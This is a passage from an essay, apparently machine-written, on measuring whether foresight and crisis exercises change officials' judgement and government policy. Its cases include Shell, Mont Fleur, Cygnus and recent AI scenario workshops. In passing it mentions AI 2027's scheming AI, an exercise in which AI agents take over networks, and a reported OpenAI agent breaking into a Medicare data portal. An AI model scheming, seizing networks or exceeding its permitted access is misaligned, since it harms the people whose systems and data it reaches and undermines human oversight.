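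The easiest way to check participants' judgement is to test whether their probabilities are consistent. The organiser can see whether each person's probabilities for competing outcomes add up to 100%, and whether they rate a detailed story as more likely than the broader event it belongs to. Someone can pass these tests and still be badly wrong, but if participants fail them more often after the exercise than before, that is a clear sign that it harmed their judgement.

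Forecasts that come due within a few months can show who was right. For each question, the organiser squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a player gives a state inspection law a 30% chance of passing by June, and raises this to 60% after the game. If the law fails, the player's score gets worse:

before: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

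after: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

If it passes, the score improves from 0.49 to 0.16. One question proves very little, so the organiser needs twenty or thirty, including some about things staying the same. Without those, an alarmed group will look wise in any year with bad news. Good short-range forecasts also don't guarantee good judgement about 2035.

Exercises are supposed to help people make decisions, and an organiser can test whether they do by giving participants an unfamiliar problem. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, studied scenario analysis with a multi-round strategy simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. The simulation measures what people do and provides the score. Four months after an AI exercise, the organiser could give players and briefing readers a new incident and ask each for a one-page response. Judges who don't know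 who played would mark the responses against criteria written beforehand, such as whether the plan names someone with the authority to shut the system down.

A last test shows whether participants have applied the game's assumptions to the real world. The organiser randomly assigns half the groups to a version in which treaties hold 80% of the time, and the other half to one in which they hold 20% of the time. Afterwards, everyone estimates the chance that a real AI treaty would last five years. If the first half's estimates average 60% and the second half's average 35%, the 25-point gap comes from a number the designer made up, and the organiser should tell the players so before they use their estimates at work.

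## Whether exercises have changed policy

An exercise can change every participant's mind without affecting what their government does. An organiser who says an exercise "influenced policy" may mean only that a deputy minister attended. It helps to sort such claims into four grades of evidence.

| Grade | What the evidence shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Officials took part | They may have agreed with the organisers already |
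| Testimony | An official says the exercise changed their thinking | People often misremember why they changed their minds |
| Citation | A policy document refers to the exercise | Officials may cite it to support something they had already decided |
| Changed decision | The decision would have been different without the exercise | Nobody can observe the other decision, so the case depends on records and argument |

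An exercise can change a decision without being cited, because an official may bring an idea back from a workshop and put it in a memo as their own. A ministry can also finish a plan before a set of scenarios is written, then praise the scenarios in the plan's foreword.

### What reviews have found

*Scenario planning in public policy* (Volkery and Ribeiro, 2009) found that governments mostly used scenarios to put an issue on the agenda or to frame it. It found much less evidence of their use in designing policies, choosing between options or carrying them out. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a project that Volkery managed and Ribeiro guided, reviewed 52 studies and found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that people often claim. The two works overlap so much that they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

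Only one of the 52 studies measured how scenarios affected an organisation's results. It compared profits, which governments don't have, and found that they were higher at British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios, but profitable firms can also better afford planners.

Later reviews are no more encouraging. Nesta's *Impact of technology foresight* (2013) describes the effect of foresight on innovation as usually indirect. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues (2015) reviewed 23 scenario projects that had involved local people and found evidence of effects lasting more than a year in only two. SOIF (2021), a foresight consultancy writing for the British government, acknowledges that the evidence is limited. OECD's *Assessing the anticipatory innovation governance context in Lithuania, Italy, and Malta* lists weak evaluation among the obstacles to using foresight in government.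 A writer for the University of Southampton reported that a conference speaker, trying to explain why foresight was not part of policymaking after thirty years, said that showing impact was hard.

These reviews mostly show that few people have checked whether exercises change policy. They don't show that exercises achieve nothing, and getting a neglected danger onto a minister's agenda may be worth a great deal. Requiring officials to use foresight won't settle the question, because they can cite it whether or not it changes the laws. The European Union has such a requirement for its impact assessments, and the board that checks them reported in 2022 that 18 had considered foresight adequately.

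### Shell and the British government

The most famous success story comes from Shell. According to Shell (2013), when the oil embargo began in October 1973, its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". This is the company's own favorable testimony about itself. Harvard Business Review (2013) makes the more modest claim that scenario planning at Shell "has never really been about predicting the future".

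Historians who have read the archives are more sceptical. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) traces much of the legend to two articles by Pierre Wack, Shell's best-known scenario writer, and to his followers in consulting. The economic historians who wrote the official company history were on Shell's payroll. In *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook (2017) argues that scenarios gained their standing through the "thought leadership" industry, which relied on the charisma of people like Wack, and doubts that scenarios changed how Shell operated. In *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, Turnbull (2022) welcomes this scepticism but finds from Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company, most clearly in its leaders' decision to warn governments.

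Turnbull traced that warning through the British national archives. In October 1971, Edward Heath, the prime minister, heard it from a senior Shell executive and from Victor Rothschild, who had been Shell's research director and now ran Heath's policy unit. They told him to expect a world energy crisis in 10 to 25 years. In May 1973, Rothschild's unit finished a report with three scenarios, in which oil rose from $2.20 a barrel to $3.75, $6 or $9. The trade department still expected prices to fall, so Heath called a private meeting to discuss the difference. Five months later the embargo began, and the price quadrupled.

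The prices in the 1973 report resembled those that Shell had given Heath, but the unit presented them as its own findings. Anyone searching government documents for references to Shell's scenarios would have missed the connection. Turnbull could make the connection because the figures matched and former and seconded Shell staff worked in the unit.

It is much harder to show that Heath would have decided anything differently without the scenarios. BP and other companies were giving similar warnings, and the emergency measures of that winter were also a response to a miners' strike. The first draft of the unit's energy-saving study concluded that saving energy offered "no solution to the immediate crisis". In April 1974, a new Labour government used the study to argue for higher electricity prices, then kept its price controls because it feared inflation.

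An exercise can also change policy for reasons other than its merit. Turnbull argues that Shell wanted to discourage governments from nationalising oil and interfering in its business, and Andersson similarly sees Shell's scenarios as tools for winning over managers, governments and the public. If Shell's warning did change British policy, it did so partly as lobbying.

Shell's later experience in Russia offers some better evidence that scenarios are useful. Vecchiato found that they helped Shell's managers notice and respond to changes in the gas industry, including some that were not in the scenarios. But a company can act on its managers' new beliefs much more easily than a government can, because it doesn't need a legislature's approval.

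### Mont Fleur and South Africa's economy

In 1991 and 1992, while South Africa was negotiating the end of apartheid, 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people met at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town. Adam Kahane, who worked on scenarios at Shell, led the discussions. The group wrote four short stories about the next ten years. In *Ostrich*, the white government refuses to settle with the majority. *Lame Duck* describes a long transition under a weak government. In *Icarus*, a popular new government crashes the economy by spending far more than it can afford. *Flight of the Flamingos* describes slow growth that everyone shares. The group published the stories in a newspaper and presented them to dozens of organisations, including political parties.

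The argument that the exercise affected policy depends mostly on *Icarus*. Two members of the group, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, were economic officials of the African National Congress, which won the 1994 election. Manuel became finance minister in 1996, the year the government adopted GEAR, a cautious economic programme, and set out to cut its deficit. Mboweni became governor of the central bank in 1999 and, according to Kahane, said in his first speech that South Africa was not Icarus.

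Participation is certain, and the testimony is unusually good because it comes from people who had real power over the budget. Manuel later told the researcher Glennifer Gillespie that Mont Fleur did not lead directly to GEAR, but that a fair amount of the policy went back to it. By then the policy had made his name, and he had an obvious reason to credit a far-sighted conversation rather than pressure from lenders.

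That pressure was real. South Africa borrowed $850 million from the International Monetary Fund in December 1993 and promised to restrain public spending. The Soviet Union, which had supported the ANC, had collapsed, and the rand fell sharply in early 1996, a few months before GEAR. A finance minister who had never heard of Icarus might well have made the same cuts. Mont Fleur may have made it easier for Manuel to defend them to his own party, since he could refer to a story that people on the left had helped to write. Minutes of party meetings from 1992 to 1996 would be the best place to look for evidence of this.

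### Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

Two pandemic exercises are famous for the opposite reason. Both found serious weaknesses, and governments had not fixed most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

In October 2016, about 950 people from the British government, the health service and local emergency groups took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the worst weeks of an influenza pandemic. The official report said Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic and made 22 detailed recommendations. By June 2020, officials had completed eight of them. The government had moved many of the responsible staff to planning for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

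Cygnus is still one of the stronger candidates for an exercise that changed a decision. Participants found that the government would need new emergency powers, and officials then drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. In March 2020 they used it as the basis for the Coronavirus Act, which passed through Parliament in under a week. Without the draft, ministers would probably have passed an emergency law anyway, but later or with more mistakes.

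Completing all 22 recommendations from Cygnus would not have fully prepared Britain for COVID-19. The exercise began when influenza was already widespread, so participants practised coping with the sick and the dead rather than stopping the spread. The official COVID-19 inquiry later found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government had received the relevant warning from Alice, a smaller exercise earlier in 2016 that got less attention. Alice dealt with MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and its participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing.

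Crimson Contagion was an American exercise that ran from January to August 2019. Federal agencies and twelve states responded to a simulated influenza strain that arrived from China, infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Officials argued over who was in charge and found that the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. The draft report is dated October 2019, about three months before the first American case of COVID-19.

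Critics often mention the two exercises together, but three months is too short to build a mask factory. The fairer criticism of the American government is that earlier exercises and reviews had found similar weaknesses. When the *New York Times* reported on Crimson Contagion in March 2020, the White House cited an order on better influenza vaccines as its response to the exercise. This is some evidence that the exercise changed policy, but the White House had a strong motive to claim that it had.

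The US Coast Guard's scenario exercise, Long View, produced ten policies meant to work in very different futures. None of the scenarios predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the policies were still good advice. According to EIPA's *Navigating Strategic Foresight in public administrations*, the Coast Guard later found that slow implementation of the policies had hampered its response to the attacks, and that it would have done better if it had adopted them at once, as planned.

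### A Canadian workshop on AI

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a day of AI scenarios. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the group included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, led two of the discussion groups.

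Participants had read a background paper with five scenarios for 2030. In one, AI stalls at about its present level. In another, advanced AI falls short of AGI and mostly obeys its users, but society becomes dangerously dependent on it. In the other three, superintelligence is controlled by two or more rivals, by a single power, or by nobody.

Officials from a senior part of government certainly took part in the workshop, but any effect on policy is hard to trace. The meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids anyone to reveal who said what, so no official is on record as having changed their mind. Participants could comment on a draft, and CIGI published the final report in 2026 with a note that it does not necessarily reflect their views or those of their organisations. No public document seems to connect the report with a Canadian decision.

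The workshop took place three days after the prime minister called an election. By convention, Canadian officials avoid major new commitments until a new government is in place, so anyone who wanted to act on the workshop had to wait, then explain it to ministers who had not been there.

It is also hard to separate the participants' conclusions from the organisers' existing beliefs, because the executive summary draws on both the discussion and background literature. The main message is that governments should prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. In the three scenarios with superintelligence, the suggested response is international cooperation, which CIGI's AI programme exists to promote. That recommendation may be right, but the choice of scenarios made it a likely result of the exercise.

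A journalist could still use Canada's access-to-information law to request the Privy Council Office's briefing notes from the weeks after the workshop. A note that recommended new work on superintelligence and mentioned the scenarios would count as a citation. Cabinet papers would show the most about decisions, but they generally stay closed for 20 years. Turnbull's evidence about Shell became public decades after Heath left office, and some of the best evidence about today's AI exercises may take as long to appear.

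### Members of Congress and readers of AI 2027

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025, attended by about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The meeting consisted of panel discussions, with no role-playing or scenario to work through, so it can't show what an exercise achieves. The report recommends more wargaming about AI, including games about loss of control and misuse by terrorists.

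Two representatives took part in the meeting, but this doesn't show that it influenced Congress. Both were already among the members most interested in AI. The report presents its policy options "for discussion purposes" and says that no participant necessarily endorses them. The basic facts about the meeting also need checking, because the report's opening page describes a different event, a June 2025 discussion about AI and biology.

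The report summarises its advice in six options, such as better government testing of AI and closer work with allies. Suppose that each had a 20% chance of happening in some form within a year even if the meeting had never taken place. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one comes true is:

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

The federation could then probably point to a success without having caused anything. The longer and vaguer a list of recommendations is, the weaker a match with later policy is as evidence of the list's influence.

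AI 2027 seems to have reached people in government. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he worried about such dangers and had read the paper by Daniel Kokotajlo, a recent guest of Douthat's. Congressional staff have also played the AI Futures Project's simulation game. But Vance did not say that the paper had changed his mind, and when Douthat asked about a pause in AI development, Vance worried that China might not pause too.

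AI 2027 is meant to show that a race could end in catastrophe, but a reader who finds its Chinese theft of American AI more convincing than its scheming AI may decide to race harder. Two months after the interview, the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose theme was winning the race. The plan does not mention AI 2027. It does call for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which fits the story's warning about scheming AI, but many researchers and companies had already been asking for that research.

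The table applies the four grades to all these cases and adds the evidence that would strengthen each one.

| Case | Best evidence so far | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell and the Heath government | Influence on a policy report, without a citation | A decision before the embargo that followed the report's advice |
| Mont Fleur | Testimony from a finance minister | Party minutes that use the scenarios to argue for lower spending |
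| Cygnus | A draft law that ministers later used | Drafting notes that give the exercise as the reason for each power |
| Crimson Contagion | The White House's claim about a vaccine order | Papers that show the order was not already planned |
| CIGI workshop | Participation | A briefing note that recommends action because of it |
| Capitol meeting | Participation | A bill whose sponsor credits the meeting |
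| AI 2027 | Testimony from Vance that he read it | A position he changed afterwards, with his reasons |

### The policy moves of autumn 2026

American policy on AI then moved quickly. On 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had that day called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. By early December, Reuters was reporting that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

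The effect of any AI crisis exercise run for officials that summer is hard to isolate, because several other events in the same months could have influenced the White House, separately or together. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to support an international effort on ways to slow automated AI development. In September, the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies backed him. *Information Age* reported that the Australian government learned the same month that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June. Anthropic was also circulating its own draft law in Congress, according to *The Next Web*.

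A rough calculation shows how little credit may be left over. Suppose the task force had an 80% chance of being created without any exercise and an 84% chance with one. If the exercise never made anyone less willing to act, the probability that it made the difference, given that the task force now exists, is:

(84 − 80) / 84 ≈ 5%

If an exercise raises the chance of a decision from 10% to 40%, and the decision is then made, there is a 75% chance that it would not have been made without the exercise. An exercise is therefore most likely to deserve credit when it leads to a decision that nobody else was pressing for, and there was little opportunity for that in the autumn of 2026.

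A resemblance between a recommendation and a later policy doesn't show that one led to the other either. The Federation of American Scientists had proposed a government-wide centre for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of the office of the director of national intelligence. The same director leads the president's task force. The proposal may have influenced that choice, but he is also an obvious person to choose for a security problem that involves several departments.

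To show convincingly that an exercise changed a policy, one would need a detail that appears in both and hardly anywhere else, like the oil prices in Rothschild's report. A recommendation to hire outside auditors is too common to trace to one source. One would also need to identify someone who could have passed the detail from the exercise to the policy's drafters, and to have dated drafts showing that it was missing before the exercise.

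Randomised trials would be stronger still, but there are few national governments to randomise. If 20% of organisations adopted an AI emergency plan within a year without an exercise and 50% did so after one, a trial would need about 36 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. The 50 American states would not be enough. A health service with several hundred hospitals could run such a trial by holding the exercise at half of them in the spring and at the rest a year later.

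### What makes a government more likely to act

The archives on Heath's government allow a fairly direct comparison of unsolicited and commissioned advice. In November 1971, Rothschild sent an unsolicited briefing on the oil threat. Heath feared that it would confuse ministers, who were waiting for the trade department's official study, and it went no further. In the spring of 1972, Heath agreed that Rothschild's unit should write its own energy report. When that report arrived with much the same message, he called ministers together to discuss it. Events had also made energy more urgent by then, but prime ministers are more likely to read advice they have asked for.

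It is often difficult to find a single client for an exercise. The European Environment Agency notes that governments may have too many objectives and interests for there to be one. OECD (2023) lists demand and a clear mandate among the conditions for using foresight, along with skills and a way to learn from the results. An organiser should be able to name the official who wants the exercise and the decision that official has to make, not just a department that is interested in AI.

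Asking decision-makers to help with the design can increase their interest. In Helsinki, the city's leading politicians and senior experts helped to organise and took part in a half-day climate simulation. Few researchers manage to get that much time with people who can change a city's decisions. In *A simulation exercise for incorporating long-term path dependencies in urgent decision-making*, Järvensivu, Räisänen and Hukkinen (2021) judged the exercise mostly by what participants learned, so whether it changed the city's decisions remains unknown.

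The exercise should also come shortly before a decision. An AI inspectorate that settles its budget in January could hold one in November, when managers can still move money from permanent staff to outside testers. If it waited until February, participants would have to wait most of a year to act on what they learned, and many might have left by then. Organisers can also check when elections are due, and after a change of government they can offer the new ministers a two-hour version.

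Officials also need actions they can take. ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), a summary of a recent article by De Vito and Taffoni, describes a gap between scenarios and action, since scenarios rarely specify what an official should do next. The gap is widest for frightening scenarios. Research on companies, cited by the European Environment Agency, suggests that managers may reject a scenario when they have no workable response to the threat it presents. An exercise in which AI agents take over every network should therefore end with at least one modest task, such as installing a backup communications system that does not depend on the phone network.

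Cygnus shows why each recommendation needs an owner. Nobody is accountable for a recommendation like "Improve coordination between agencies". A better version names one official, a date, a budget and the person who will check. It should also protect the official's time, because Britain had pandemic plans and staff responsible for them, but the government gave those staff more urgent work. Before participants leave, an organiser can ask which existing task they would drop to make room for the new one. If they can't name any, the recommendation will probably be abandoned in the next emergency.

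Repeating an exercise teaches new officials what their predecessors knew and shows which weaknesses remain. Several Dutch public bodies regularly publish scenarios, and *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, 2019) reports that officials use them in national water policy. A repeat exercise should start with the previous recommendations and test whether the fixes work. If the same shortage of inspectors appears three years in a row, the organiser should stop running the exercise and take the three reports to whoever controls the budget.

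Organisers can also collect evidence of a changed decision as they go, with very little effort. Before the exercise, the decision-maker writes down what they intend to do and how sure they are, and gives this to someone outside the team. For example, the head of the AI inspectorate might write in October that they are 85% sure of hiring forty permanent inspectors, then in January hire twenty-five and spend the rest of the money on outside testers. The organiser can then ask what changed, check the answer against the notes from the exercise, and find out whether a budget cut or a news story would explain the change just as well.
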